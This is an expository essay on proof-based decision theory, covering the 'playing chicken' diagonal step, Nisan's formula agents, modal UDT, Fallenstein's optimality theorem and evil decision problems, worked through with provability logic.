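Another proposal was to give every agent a small chance of acting at random, so that no action is ever impossible. But in Newcomb's problem, U calls A twice. If one random event changes both calls, whoever set up the problem has told A where its copies are, which A was supposed to discover. If the calls vary independently, a random change in the choice doesn't change the prediction, and A again treats the contents of box 2 as fixed. Demski and Garrabrant add that randomness may give a bad picture of the alternatives. Suppose an agent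 almost always goes left, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It will expect going right to turn out badly because it would be malfunctioning, and it may keep going left for that reason alone.

Before comparing outcomes, an agent using Nesov's remedy takes any action that T proves it will not take. It does not try to sort implications.

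## How can an agent keep its action beyond the reach of its own proofs?

In a comment on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Nesov recalls working out his rule in April 2011, in the form "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity." That December, Slepnev suggested a thought experiment about an agent with an oracle. Nesov noticed that the rule gave a much cleaner result in that thought experiment, and Slepnev wrote up the two together.

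### The 2011 algorithm

Like Benson-Tilsen's agent, A can ask the oracle whether T proves a given sentence. It does the following:

1. For each action a in turn, ask whether T proves A() ≠ a. If it does, take a and stop.
2. For each action a, find a number u such that T proves A() = a → U() = u. If some action has no such u, give up. (Slepnev's wording is "break down and cry because the universe is unfair".)
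3. Take the action with the highest u.

Step 1 is the diagonal step. Slepnev calls it "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers head towards each other, each daring the other to swerve.

The oracle can answer A's questions, even though A consults the oracle, because A only asks whether a search through T's proofs succeeds, and that search is an ordinary program that uses no oracle. T needs some axioms about the oracle. Slepnev thinks an axiom that the same question always gets the same answer is enough for the Newcomb proof, but one can also define the oracle's answers in T, and the arguments below assume this.

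The oracle also avoids the problem that the program e left open. An agent has to act, but T proves the output of any ordinary program that halts. A differs from an ordinary program because it consults an oracle. When the oracle answers "no", a certain search never succeeds, and T may be unable to prove that. So A can halt and act even though T cannot verify its run.

### Two lemmas for Newcomb's problem

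Slepnev's proof that the agent takes only box 2 has two parts.

*Lemma 1.* As before, T proves A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000 and A() = 2 → U() = 1,000 from the code of U alone.

*Lemma 2.* If T is sound, it proves no other value of U() for either action. Suppose T proved A() = 1 → U() = 42. By Lemma 1, T would then also prove A() ≠ 1. Step 1 would therefore find at least one action that T refutes, and A would take the first one found. T would have proved that A does not take that action, so T would be unsound. The same argument works for action 2.

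If T is sound, step 1 finds nothing, step 2 finds exactly the values 1,000,000 and 1,000, and A takes only box 2. This argument needs no limit on the length of proofs. The order of A's search does not matter either, because each action has only one value to find.

T cannot prove that A() = 1. If it did, it would also prove that A() ≠ 2, and A would take both boxes. Slepnev's argument avoids this problem because A checks only what T proves, and the argument belongs to a stronger theory, such as set theory if T is PA. This answers a commenter who concluded that Slepnev's proof must be unsound, on the grounds that anyone who knows that A() = 1 also knows that A() ≠ 2.

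The proof also works for other worlds in which T proves a value for each action. A gives up in the remaining worlds. Slepnev hoped that the worlds where A doesn't give up would roughly match the "fair" decision problems, where the payoff depends only on the agent's action, but he had no strong argument for this.

A reader proposed dropping step 1, in which the agent takes a refuted action, and having it choose the best of the actions that T does not refute. Nesov replied that if T proves A() = 1, such an agent takes action 1 because T proves that it will, no matter how much utility the alternatives would have given. He called this fatalist, because the agent is working out what the laws of nature imply it will do when it should be deciding what to do.

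### What a proof against an action would imply

Step 1 adapts the program e for use in a decision-maker. e searches forever for a proof that it does not output some number, but A queries the oracle about whether such a proof exists for any of its own actions. The answer is "no", so A can go on to compare outcomes. If T is sound, it cannot rule out any of A's actions, just as it cannot rule out any output of e, so T + "A() = a" is consistent for every action a.

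The consistency of T was enough for e, but A needs slightly more. Slepnev's post originally stated that a proof of A() ≠ 1 would make T inconsistent, and he changed this to "unsound" after a reader objected. Slepnev and another commenter worked out that which of the two follows depends on the order in which step 1 checks the actions. Suppose there are two actions, a and b, and step 1 checks a first.

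Suppose T proves A() ≠ a.

1. By Σ1-completeness, T proves □(A() ≠ a).
2. From A's code, T proves □(A() ≠ a) → A() = a.
3. T therefore proves A() = a as well as A() ≠ a, so it is inconsistent.

Now suppose T proves A() ≠ b.

1. T proves □(A() ≠ b), again by Σ1-completeness.
2. From A's code, T then proves that A takes b unless it has already stopped at a.
3. Since T proves that A does not take b, it proves that A stopped at a, and hence □(A() ≠ a).
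4. T can carry out the argument about a, so it proves its own inconsistency.

This time T need not be inconsistent. If it is consistent, it has proved a false Σ1 sentence and is therefore unsound. For example, PA + ¬Con(PA) proves its own inconsistency, so it proves that A takes a, and therefore that A does not take b. But because it is consistent, it does not prove A() ≠ a. A therefore passes over a, finds the proof that it does not take b, and takes b regardless of the utility U returns.

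| Condition on T | A takes |
|---|---|
| T is inconsistent | a |
| T is consistent but proves its own inconsistency | b |
| T does not prove its own inconsistency | the action with the higher proven outcome, if step 2 finds both values |

Every Σ1-sound T meets the last condition, so T need not be fully sound. With more than two actions, there are further exceptional cases. For instance, if T proves "T proves its own inconsistency" but does not prove its own inconsistency, A takes the third action it checks. Σ1-soundness excludes all of these cases too.

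### Consistent theories of every action's consequences

Nesov read the result as a general way to construct alternatives. Let T be any theory that describes the actual world and the agent's place in it. If the agent has the diagonal step, adding "A() = a" to T gives a consistent theory of the consequences of a, for every action a. In Newcomb's problem, T + "A() = 2" proves that box 2 is empty and that the agent gets $1,000. If T refuted action 2, the extended theory would be inconsistent and would also prove that the agent gets a billion. By the completeness theorem, each of these consistent theories has a model, so each alternative is at least a possible structure, even though A takes only one action.

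Nesov soon found the construction less interesting than he had hoped. One can get much the same effect by replacing A in the world with an equivalent agent that T cannot analyse, but this requires finding every place where the world depends on A, which was the original problem. He then wondered whether A could make itself incomprehensible to T without anyone modifying the world, but it wasn't clear to him that this would help an outside observer who cannot change A's code.

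His doubt is justified, because the diagonal step does not locate the agent. When Newcomb's predictor runs A2, a program written differently from A, the agent treats the prediction as depending on its choice only because T proves A2() = A(). The diagonal step only keeps a proof about A's action from making such deductions worthless. If T cannot prove that A2 agrees with A, the diagonal step does not supply the missing proof.

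### An agent that is a formula

Nisan (2012), in *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, replaces the oracle program with a formula of PA. The world U now gives a pair of payoffs, one for each of two players, and the agent's formula has two inputs, the code of U and the player's number. The actions are C and D, for "cooperate" and "defect". For a given U and player, with A for the player's action, the definition is:

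- A = D if PA proves A = C;
- otherwise, A = C if PA proves A = D;
- otherwise, A = C if there are numbers x > y for which PA proves that C gives the player x and D gives the player y;
- otherwise, A = D.

This definition uses A's own formula inside "PA proves", so the diagonal lemma supplies a formula that satisfies it. The formula always has a value, but no program can compute it by following the definition, because the program would have to establish that PA lacks certain proofs. Nisan notes that if a program did compute the value, PA would prove which action the agent takes.

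Nisan assumes that PA + Con(PA) is consistent, so PA does not prove its own inconsistency. The first two clauses then never apply. When C simply yields one amount and D another, the agent takes C if and only if C yields more.

A harder test is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two players who use the same formula. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator −1. Each player would do better by defecting if the other's action were fixed. But the players' actions are related, and PA can prove that they are the same by considering three cases:

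1. If PA is inconsistent, both players defect, by the first clause.
2. If PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, both cooperate, by the second clause.
3. Otherwise, neither of those clauses applies. Suppose player 0 cooperates. Then for some x > y, PA proves that cooperating gives player 0 x and defecting gives y. Cooperating can only pay 1 or −1, and defecting only 0 or 2, and any other values would let PA refute an action. So x = 1 and y = 0, which means that PA proves that the two players take the same action. It then proves the same payoffs for player 1, who therefore cooperates too. The same argument works with the players exchanged.

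PA thus proves that the players act alike, and that cooperating gives 1 and defecting gives 0. Both players therefore cooperate by the third clause. The first two cases never arise, but the proof has to include them because PA cannot prove that they don't.

The formula treats C and D differently because D is the default. Nisan therefore also considered the same game with the effects of C and D swapped, and later proved that the players still reach the outcome that is better for both.

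### When is the diagonal step necessary?

Some agents choose well without a diagonal step. The agent in Benson-Tilsen's paper, for example, keeps the first provable outcome on each action's list, but it chooses well only with some search orders. A theorem in the paper shows what the agent chooses in general.

The theorem assumes that PA is sound, that there are finitely many actions, and that U's payoff depends only on which action the agent takes. It also assumes that PA proves the proper implication for each action and can prove the order in which the agent asks. Let u_i be the real outcome of action i and f_i the outcome the agent tries first for that action.

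For each action i, the agent keeps either u_i or f_i. PA proves the implication for u_i, so the agent keeps a different outcome only if PA proves the implication for that outcome too. PA then refutes action i and so proves the implication for every outcome, including f_i. The agent tries f_i first, so it keeps f_i. PA can carry out this argument.

One outcome *beats* another if it is higher, or if the two are equal and the tie-break rule favours the first one's action. Action k *dominates* action i if u_k and f_k both beat f_i. In that case, if the agent keeps f_i for i, it prefers k to i whether it keeps u_k or f_k for k.

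The theorem is that the agent takes the only action that no other action dominates and that dominates every action whose real outcome beats its own. The proof uses Löb's theorem twice:

1. Suppose k dominates i. Reason in PA, and suppose that PA refutes i. The agent then keeps f_i for i, and whatever it keeps for k beats f_i, so it does not take i. PA therefore proves □(A() ≠ i) → A() ≠ i, and by Löb's theorem it proves A() ≠ i. Since PA is sound, the agent does not take i.
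2. Suppose the agent takes k although u_i beats u_k. PA does not refute k, so the agent kept u_k. It must have kept f_i for i, since it would otherwise have preferred i, and u_k beats f_i. If f_k did not beat f_i, PA could prove that the agent keeps f_i for i and that, if PA refutes k, the agent keeps the lower-ranked f_k for k. PA would then prove □(A() ≠ k) → A() ≠ k, and so refute k. Hence f_k also beats f_i, and k dominates i.
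3. No two actions can both qualify. The one with the worse real outcome would have to dominate the other, which rules the other out.

In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the agent tries 5 first for the $5 bill and 0 first for the $10 bill. The outcomes u and f for the $5 bill are both 5, which is greater than 0, so taking the $5 bill dominates taking the $10 bill, and the agent takes the $5 bill.

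If the agent instead tries 10, the highest possible outcome, first for both bills, it takes the $10 bill. Taking the $5 bill actually pays 5, which does not beat 10, so it no longer dominates taking the $10 bill.

We can also begin both lists with an artificial outcome ∞ that beats every number. If PA proved that the agent does not take some action, the agent would record ∞ as that action's outcome and then take one of the actions PA had ruled out. Since PA is sound, it never rules out any action. Trying ∞ first therefore has the same effect as the diagonal step, without a separate rule.

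Starting with the highest real outcome is slightly different, because PA may then prove which action the agent takes. If ties go to the $10 bill, PA proves that the agent keeps 10 for that bill and that nothing on either list is higher. PA therefore proves that the agent takes the $10, which does no harm.

Benson-Tilsen concludes that "playing chicken" is the only way to win. More exactly, if the designer knows the actions and the possible outcomes, but not which action leads to which outcome, the agent is guaranteed the best available result only if every list starts with ∞ or the highest possible outcome. To prove this corollary, let i be the action with the lowest first-tried outcome, f_i, and suppose some possible outcome y is higher than f_i. Another action k may lead to y. Then k dominates i, so the agent never takes i, however good u_i is.

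This proof works only if an outcome better than y is possible, since otherwise the agent loses nothing by taking k. Without that condition there are exceptions. Suppose there are two actions, the only possible payoffs are 0 and 1, and ties go to action 1. An agent that tries 0 first for action 1 and 1 first for action 2 always gets the best available payoff, even though its list for action 1 starts with the lowest.

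The corollary also applies only to agents that keep the first provable outcome for each action. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* describes an alternative agent that looks for lower bounds, theorems of the form A() = a → U() ≥ u, and acts on the highest bound it finds within a limit. In Newcomb's problem, a large enough limit includes the proof that action 1 pays at least 1,000,000, so the agent acts on a bound at least that high. If T is sound, that bound is true of the action the agent takes, so it must take only box 2. This agent has no diagonal step, but it brings back the arbitrary limit that Slepnev wanted to avoid.

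### Does the agent sabotage its self-knowledge?

Benson-Tilsen finds the diagonal step unsatisfying because the agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its self-knowledge. But T still contains the code of A and U, and it still proves what each action leads to. With two actions, adding the true axiom that T does not prove its own inconsistency is enough to prove that A takes the better one. So an observer who accepts that axiom can predict the agent's action, even though T, the theory the agent consults before acting, cannot prove what it will be.

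In another respect the loss is larger than it looks, because T must also be unable to prove anything that would reveal the action. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that always pictures a number just before choosing it. Brain scans might let us prove that the agent pictures 5 without first proving that it takes the $5. If we also know that taking the $10 would mean picturing 10, then supposing that it takes the $10 leads to a contradiction, from which any payoff follows. The post argues that the diagonal step does not prevent this, because the proof is about what the agent pictures and not about its action.

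This argument fails against Slepnev's algorithm. The two facts about the picture together imply that the agent does not take the $10, and step 1 checks whether T proves this by any route. If T proved it, the agent would take the $10, and the prediction about the picture would be false. A sound T therefore cannot contain such scans of this agent. It is harder to answer the post's wider complaint that the step is a hack, avoiding one contradiction without defining what counterfactuals are. T + "A() = a" consistently describes a world in which A takes a, but a consistent description is not necessarily the right one.

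The rule would also make an agent press a disastrous button if the agent proved that it would not press it. This never happens with a Σ1-sound T, but with PA + ¬Con(PA) the agent takes b however bad b is. A mistake in such an agent's axioms can thus lead directly to an action that no comparison of outcomes supports.

Benson-Tilsen takes the search-order result as some small evidence that agents who know all the logical consequences of their beliefs cannot avoid crippling their self-knowledge. Probabilities don't obviously help, because an agent that conditions on "I take a" has no defined answer if that sentence has probability 0. The natural counterpart of the diagonal step is to immediately take any action with probability 0, but in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical sentences, this may only make the action's probability infinitesimal. Benson-Tilsen therefore recommends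 studying agents that are uncertain about the consequences of their own beliefs.

### Would the agent delete the step?

An agent that can rewrite its own code might remove the diagonal step as unused code, since no action ever results from it when T is Σ1-sound. Benson-Tilsen leaves open whether the agent would do so. The step does change what T can prove about the agent, and without it, an agent with an unlucky search order takes the $5.

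T's proofs are a poor guide to this decision. Suppose A must hand the five-and-ten problem to one of two successors that also reason in T. One has the diagonal step, and the other lacks it and tries the value 5 first for the $5 bill and 0 first for the $10 bill. T proves that the successor without the step gets $5. The successor with the step gets $10, but T cannot prove this because it cannot prove which bill that successor takes. A therefore cannot find a value for choosing the better successor, and gives up at step 2.

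An agent that reasons in T plus the axiom that T does not prove its own inconsistency can prove that the successor with the step gets $10, so it has a reason to keep the step in a successor that reasons in T. But the difficulty returns if the successor uses the same stronger theory. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes the general dilemma for agents that require a proof before they approve a change to themselves. If their methods of reasoning about successors are too powerful, the agents become inconsistent and may approve obviously bad changes, but if the methods are too weak, the agents cannot approve even obviously good ones.

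An agent that builds the effect into its search order, by trying ∞ first, has no separate diagonal step to delete, but if it can rewrite its code, it can also change the order. Demski's *Understanding Trust* studies which properties of an agent persist when it can modify itself, and sketches results for several versions of updateless decision theory. Those agents maximise expected utility, so the results do not directly settle whether a proof-based agent would keep its diagonal step.

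## How does modal decision theory handle an agent's reference to itself?

Benson-Tilsen's agent needs no separate diagonal step if its search begins with the right outcome. The same is true of a later version of Slepnev's agent, which he wrote as a set of provability logic formulas. In provability logic, one can calculate, rank by rank, what the agent does and what its theory can prove about it. The base theory is PA, and □ stands for provability in PA unless stated otherwise.

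### A decision as a fixed point

The smallest case has one sentence A, "the agent acts", and one sentence O, which the agent wants to be true. Slepnev, writing under the username cousin_it (2017), in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, defines the agent by

A ↔ □(A → O).

The agent acts if and only if PA proves that acting implies O. O can itself depend on A, and the fixed-point theorem then determines both:

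| O is | A is equivalent to | Does the agent act? | Is O true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⊤ | ⊤ | yes | yes |
| ⊥ | □⊥ | no | no |
| A | ⊤ | yes | yes |
| ¬A | □⊥ | no | yes |

O is true in every row except the second, where no action could make it true. In the last row, A → ¬A is equivalent to ¬A, so the agent acts if and only if PA proves that it does not.

A and O are both sentences about the natural numbers, so neither causes the other in the ordinary sense. cousin_it calls the dependence between them "logical causality". Demski objected in a comment that this name suggests the construction can evaluate any mathematical supposition, such as "what if π were 3?", when it only handles suppositions about the agent's own action.

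The general definitions allow several actions and outcomes. Let a_i mean "the agent takes action i" and u_j mean "outcome j occurs", with outcomes numbered from best to worst.

- A *modal decision problem* is a list of formulas P_1, …, P_n in the variables a_1, …, a_m. P_j gives the condition under which outcome j occurs.
- A *modal decision theory* is a list of formulas T_1, …, T_m in the variables u_1, …, u_n. T_i gives the condition under which the agent takes action i, and every u_j in it must be inside a □.

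GL must also prove that the agent takes exactly one action and that exactly one outcome follows. To find out what happens when the decision theory meets the problem, we solve the two lists together:

A_i ↔ T_i(U_1, …, U_n) and U_j ↔ P_j(A_1, …, A_m).

The solution gives the agent's actual action and the actual outcome.

The restriction to boxes applies only to the agent. A world program can run the agent and react to its output, as Newcomb's predictor does. If the agent also ran the world, the world would run the agent again, and neither would ever finish. So the agent has to reason about the world's code, which in GL means using □.

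Boxes on one side are enough for the fixed-point theorem to apply. If we substitute the formulas P_j for the u_j in T_i, every a_i ends up inside a box, even if it was outside all boxes in P_j. Without any boxes, an agent defined by a ↔ ¬u in a world defined by u ↔ a would satisfy a ↔ ¬a, which has no solution.

The solution is also unique up to provable equivalence. *A primer on provability logic* points out that uniqueness holds even among sentences of arithmetic that no modal formula expresses. If we write an agent as a program with an oracle, and PA proves that its action satisfies the equations, then PA also proves that the action is equivalent to the modal solution. We can therefore describe an agent as a program and use ranks to calculate what it does.

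### Modal UDT

Modal UDT is the decision theory that follows this procedure:

1. For each outcome j, from best to worst, go through the actions i in a fixed order and ask whether PA proves A_i → U_j. At the first "yes", take action i and stop.
2. If every answer is "no", take a default action.

Each question is a formula of the form □(A_i → U_j), and we can write the whole procedure as a combination of such formulas. For two actions and two outcomes, with action 1 tried first and also the default, the agent takes action 2 in the following case and action 1 otherwise:

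A_2 ↔ ¬□(A_1 → U_1) ∧ [□(A_2 → U_1) ∨ (¬□(A_1 → U_2) ∧ □(A_2 → U_2))].

The original version in cousin_it's post collects all the provable implications and picks one with the best outcome, which gives the same result as the best-first search. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) writes the best-first search as a program of a few lines. The paper presents it as a definition of choosing the best action, not as a practical algorithm, because the program needs an oracle to learn that a proof does not exist.

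If the search stops at outcome j and action i, the agent really gets outcome j. PA proves A_i → U_j, and PA is sound, so the implication is true. The agent takes action i, so A_i is true, and therefore U_j is true. (There is no such guarantee if the agent falls back on its default.)

That alone does not make the choice good. The agent that took the $5 bill also got the payoff it had proved it would get, but it had accepted a spurious value for the $10 bill. Modal UDT avoids this mistake by checking the best outcome first.

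### How best-first search replaces the diagonal step

Suppose PA proves ¬A_i for some action i. Then PA proves A_i → U_j for every j, including j = 1, the best outcome. The search therefore stops while checking outcome 1, at action i or earlier. PA proves A_k → U_1 for the action k where the search stops, so by soundness the agent gets outcome 1.

Suppose PA refutes no action. Then no implication is spurious, and PA proves at most one outcome for each action. The agent takes an action with the best outcome that PA can prove.

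So either the agent gets the best outcome on its list, or PA refutes none of its actions. cousin_it's post originally claimed that PA never proves a spurious implication about this agent. Fallenstein pointed out in the comments that PA can prove one if the agent gets the best outcome anyway, and orthonormal added that only the "malignant" ones need to be ruled out.

Demski described the search as implicitly containing "a sort of chicken rule", because an agent that can prove it will not take an action can also prove that the action leads to something wonderful. The 2011 agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* needed an explicit rule because it looked for only one value for each action and might have found a spurious one. The two rules differ slightly. If PA proves that the agent will not take some action, the explicit rule makes the agent take such an action. Modal UDT may instead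 stop earlier at another action that really does lead to the best outcome, which is consistent with PA's proof.

The protection depends on the agent reasoning about itself. Soares and Fallenstein give an example in which the same search analyses a different program. The actions High, Med and Low have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and the program always outputs Low. PA proves that the program does not output Med, and therefore that if it outputs Med, the payoff is 3. A search that tries Med before High recommends Med. Nothing corrects the mistake, because the recommendation does not affect what the program does. When modal UDT analyses itself, taking Med would make the premise "the agent does not take Med" false, so a sound theory could not have proved it.

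### The search order decides what PA can prove

In the simplest decision problem, action 1 leads to the best outcome and action 2 to the second best:

U_1 ↔ A_1 and U_2 ↔ A_2.

If the agent tries action 1 first, it starts by checking whether PA proves A_1 → U_1. This is equivalent to the tautology A_1 → A_1, so PA proves it and the agent takes action 1. PA can prove all of this, so A_1 is equivalent to ⊤. PA therefore also refutes A_2 and proves the spurious implication A_2 → U_1, but the agent has already stopped searching.

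If the agent tries action 2 first, its first question is whether PA proves A_2 → U_1. Since U_1 is equivalent to A_1, and the agent cannot take both actions, this implication is equivalent to ¬A_2. So the agent takes action 2 if PA proves that it does not. Otherwise it asks about A_1 → U_1, gets a "yes" and takes action 1. Hence

A_2 ↔ □¬A_2.

The solution is □⊥, so A_2 is equivalent to □⊥ and A_1 to ¬□⊥. PA is consistent, so the agent takes action 1 and gets the best outcome, as before. But now PA cannot prove that the agent takes action 1, since that would amount to proving Con(PA).

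The two agents make the same choice in the same world, but PA can prove only the first agent's action. Neither program contains a rule about hiding anything. Swapping two items in the first agent's search order turns it into the second.

The order matters less if the list of outcomes starts with one that the agent cannot reach. Soares and Fallenstein consider a Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical agent. The payoff is 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Identical agents do the same thing, so neither 3 nor 0 can occur, but the agent still checks 3 first. Since it cannot get 3, PA proves "If I cooperate, I get 3" only if PA proves that the agent does not cooperate. The same holds for defecting. The first pass through the actions is therefore the same as the explicit diagonal step, with the unreachable payoff in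 the role of Benson-Tilsen's ∞.

With C for "the agent cooperates" and D for "the agent defects", and with cooperation tried first, the ranks give:

| Rank | □¬C | □¬D | The agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | cooperates |
| 1 | false | true | defects |
| 2 | false | false | cooperates |
| 3 | false | false | cooperates |

From rank 2 on, the first pass finds nothing. The agent then checks the payoff 2, PA proves that cooperating leads to it, and the agent cooperates. Both actions occur in the table, so PA cannot prove which one the agent takes. If the agent tries defection first, it defects only at rank 0, and again PA cannot prove which action it takes. In general, if no action leads to the best outcome on the list, PA cannot refute any action, because if it refuted one, the agent would have to get that outcome.

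The row for rank 1 also shows why the argument needs soundness as well as consistency. Soares and Fallenstein derive modal UDT's success from the consistency of PA, and the conclusion holds because PA is also sound. But if the agent searches for proofs in PA + ¬Con(PA), which is consistent but unsound, it takes the second action it checks, as the 2011 agent does. That action is to defect, so the agent gets 1 when it could have got 2.

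Although the procedure calls for an oracle, an ordinary program can find out what modal UDT does in any modal decision problem, because filling in such a table is a finite calculation. PA proves the output of every program that halts, so it proves that the table-filling program prints "cooperate". But it can't prove that this output matches the agent's action, because it would first have to rule out ranks 0 and 1.

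### A strong enough theory finds the best action

Modal UDT gets the best outcome it can prove some action leads to, but PA may be too weak to prove what the best action leads to. Fallenstein showed that for a large class of problems, using a stronger theory is enough for the agent to get the best outcome.

The class consists of the *provably extensional* problems, in which GL proves that agents who take the same action get the same outcome. Formally, for two lists of actions a and b, GL proves

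(a_1 ↔ b_1) ∧ … ∧ (a_m ↔ b_m) → (P_j(a) ↔ P_j(b))

for every j. This is one way of defining a fair problem, in which the payoff depends on what the agent does and not on how it decided. Every problem in which the action variables occur only outside boxes is provably extensional.

If the outcome depends on what can be proved about the agent, two agents may take the same action and get different outcomes. For example, one agent takes action 1 without any reasoning. The modal UDT agent that tries action 2 first in the simplest problem also takes action 1, but PA proves this only of the first agent. If a world gives the best outcome exactly when PA proves that the agent takes action 1, the first agent gets the best outcome and the second doesn't.

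The stronger theories add only statements about consistency. Let PA+n be PA with the extra axiom ¬□^n⊥, where □^n⊥ is ⊥ with n boxes in front of it. PA+0 is PA itself, PA+1 adds the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. All these axioms are true. The formula ¬□^n⊥ is false at the ranks below n and true from rank n onwards, so PA+n proves a formula without variables if and only if that formula is true at rank n and at all higher ranks.

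GL can still describe an agent that uses PA+n, because PA+n proves φ if and only if PA proves ¬□^n⊥ → φ. We replace each □φ in the definition of modal UDT with □(¬□^n⊥ → φ).

The theorem is that for every provably extensional problem, there is an n such that modal UDT using PA+n gets the best outcome that any agent can get. Any larger n also works. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take an agent that always takes action i. Putting ⊤ for a_i and ⊥ for the other actions turns each P_j into a formula without variables. Exactly one of these formulas is true. Call the corresponding outcome f(i).
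2. A formula without variables has a constant truth value from some rank onwards. Choose n so large that all the formulas from step 1, for all the actions, are constant from rank n. Then PA+n proves that an agent that always takes action i gets f(i).
3. Now let A_1, …, A_m describe modal UDT using PA+n. If A_i is true, the agent takes the same action as the one in step 1, and because the problem is provably extensional, it gets the same outcome. So PA+n proves A_i → U_f(i) for every action i.
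4. Let j be the best of the outcomes f(1), …, f(m). The search finds a provable implication for j, unless it has already stopped at an outcome at least as good. PA+n is sound, so the agent gets the outcome at which the search stops.
5. Every agent takes some action i and gets f(i), so none can do better than j. The agent therefore gets exactly j.

The rank calculation also gives an upper bound on the n required. A formula with k boxes is constant from rank k onwards, so n need not exceed the number of boxes in the longest formula P_j. If the problem contains no boxes, PA is enough.

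Fallenstein's first proof used a less natural extension of PA, which added the true table of actions and outcomes as an axiom. This comes close to giving the agent the answer. A comment on *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* explains that a strong enough consistency axiom can replace the table, because it settles every modal formula without variables. This makes the theorem more interesting, because the extra axioms all come from one infinite series, ¬□⊥, ¬□□⊥, ¬□□□⊥ and so on, and only the number of boxes depends on the problem. The comment calls the underlying fact about GL an unpublished folk theorem, but a later note traces it to Boolos.

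The post proves that modal UDT does at least as well as any rival modal decision theory on any provably extensional problem, provided that modal UDT's theory is sound and proves which action the rival takes and which outcome it gets. The proof needs only steps 3 and 4, applied to the rival's action. By extensionality, modal UDT can prove that taking the same action would give it the same outcome, so it stops there or at something no worse. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* also reports that Fallenstein checked the optimality result for a version of modal UDT with an explicit diagonal step.

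Giving the agent a stronger theory does not enable it to prove which action it will take. In the simplest problem, with action 2 tried first, modal UDT using PA+n takes action 2 at every rank up to n and action 1 at every higher rank. PA+n cannot prove which action this agent takes, but PA+(n+1) can, so strengthening the agent's theory only means that an observer needs a stronger theory to predict the agent.

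### When the agent's theory is too weak

The number n depends on the problem, and no single n works for all provably extensional problems. A problem that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent, and action 2 if it is not, already defeats one version of modal UDT using PA:

U_1 ↔ (A_1 ∧ ¬□⊥) ∨ (A_2 ∧ □⊥).

Any other combination gives the second-best outcome. PA is consistent, so action 1 is the right choice, but PA cannot prove that. One might expect it to prove nothing about either action, which would leave the agent with its default. The agent's own search order gives PA more to work with, however. Suppose the agent tries action 1 first:

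| Rank | □⊥ | The agent takes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | action 1 | second best |
| 1 | false | action 2 | second best |
| 2 | false | action 1 | best |
| 3 | false | action 2 | second best |
| 4 | false | action 2 | second best |

Nothing changes from rank 3 onwards, so the agent really takes action 2 and gets the second-best outcome. PA proves no outcome for action 1, so the agent stops at A_2 → U_2, the only implication it can find. PA proves this implication because, if PA were inconsistent, every question would get a "yes" and the agent would take action 1. So if the agent takes action 2, PA is consistent, and action 2 then gives only the second-best outcome.

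If the agent considers action 2 first, the same kind of argument helps it. The agent would now take action 2 if PA were inconsistent, so PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, then PA is consistent and the outcome is the best one. The agent therefore takes action 1. But this is luck, because the proof infers the consistency of PA from the agent's action, which doesn't affect whether PA is consistent.

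An agent that uses PA+1 solves the problem with either search order, as the theorem predicts for a formula in which □ appears only as □⊥. But if the reward depends on whether PA+1 is consistent, the version that tries action 1 first fails again. The same holds for every n, with PA+n in place of PA+1.

### Evil problems

For any modal decision theory with at least two actions, Fallenstein constructs a provably extensional problem on which the theory fails. In this "evil" problem, an agent gets the second-best outcome if it takes the same action as the theory, and the best outcome if it takes any other action.

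The problem has to mention what the chosen decision theory T does on that very problem. The fixed-point theorem makes this possible. Let B_1, …, B_m describe T's action. When T itself faces the problem, "the agent agrees with B" means "B agrees with B", so we can find B by solving

B_i ↔ T_i(B differs from B, B agrees with B),

where the two entries are the conditions for the best and second-best outcomes, and any further outcomes never occur. T mentions them only inside boxes, so there is a solution, and it contains no variables. We then insert this B into the problem once and for all. An agent's own action now occurs only outside boxes, in the comparison with B, which makes the problem provably extensional.

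T always agrees with itself, so it gets the second-best outcome, while an agent that takes a different action without any reasoning gets the best one.

When modal UDT uses PA and has two actions, with action 1 tried first, PA proves that the agent never gets the best outcome, so the first pass is again the explicit diagonal step. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent takes action 1 at rank 0, action 2 at rank 1, and action 1 from rank 2 onwards. It therefore actually takes action 1 and gets the second-best outcome, while an agent that always takes action 2 gets the best.

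The optimality theorem still applies. PA+2 excludes ranks 0 and 1, so it proves that B is action 1, and therefore that action 2 leads to the best outcome for any other agent. Modal UDT using PA+2 takes action 2, but it is a different decision theory from modal UDT using PA and has an evil problem of its own. Some version of modal UDT solves each provably extensional problem, but no modal decision theory solves them all.

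How much of a failure this is depends on what we compare T with. If we replace T with another agent and keep B the same, the new agent may do better. But if T itself had chosen differently, B would presumably have been different too, and T would still have got the second-best outcome. Modal UDT's proofs correspond to the second comparison. In the example, PA proves both A_1 → U_2 and A_2 → U_2, so by the agent's own reckoning neither action was better.

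The winning agent also needn't be wiser than T. It wins because it happens to act differently, or because its theory is strong enough to prove what T does. By the comparison result, modal UDT would match any rival whose action and outcome T's theory could prove in advance. T cannot use such information about itself, because it ends up taking B whatever it concludes.

The optimality theorem applies only to provably extensional problems. In one problem outside this class, modal UDT rejects an action that would bring the best outcome, because PA proves that the action leads to the worst.

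## What goes wrong when an agent's alternatives exist only in non-standard models?

Fallenstein devised a variant of the five-and-ten problem to expose a side effect of the diagonal step. That step ensures that PA never proves the agent won't take a given action, so each action occurs in some model of PA. But the actions the agent doesn't take occur only in non-standard models, so what the agent can prove about them depends on what happens in those models.

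### Where an untaken action happens

By the completeness theorem, PA proves A() = a → U() = u if and only if U returns u in every model of PA in which A takes a. These models include the standard one if A actually takes a, and are all non-standard otherwise.

Suppose that, for Slepnev's 2011 agent A, PA proves an outcome for every action and b has the best one. In any model, A either stops at the diagonal step or compares the outcomes and takes b. So if A takes some other action a in a non-standard model, it stopped at a in the diagonal step, and □(A() ≠ a) is true in that model. The model contains a "proof", with a non-standard code, that A does not take a, and A takes a because of that "proof".

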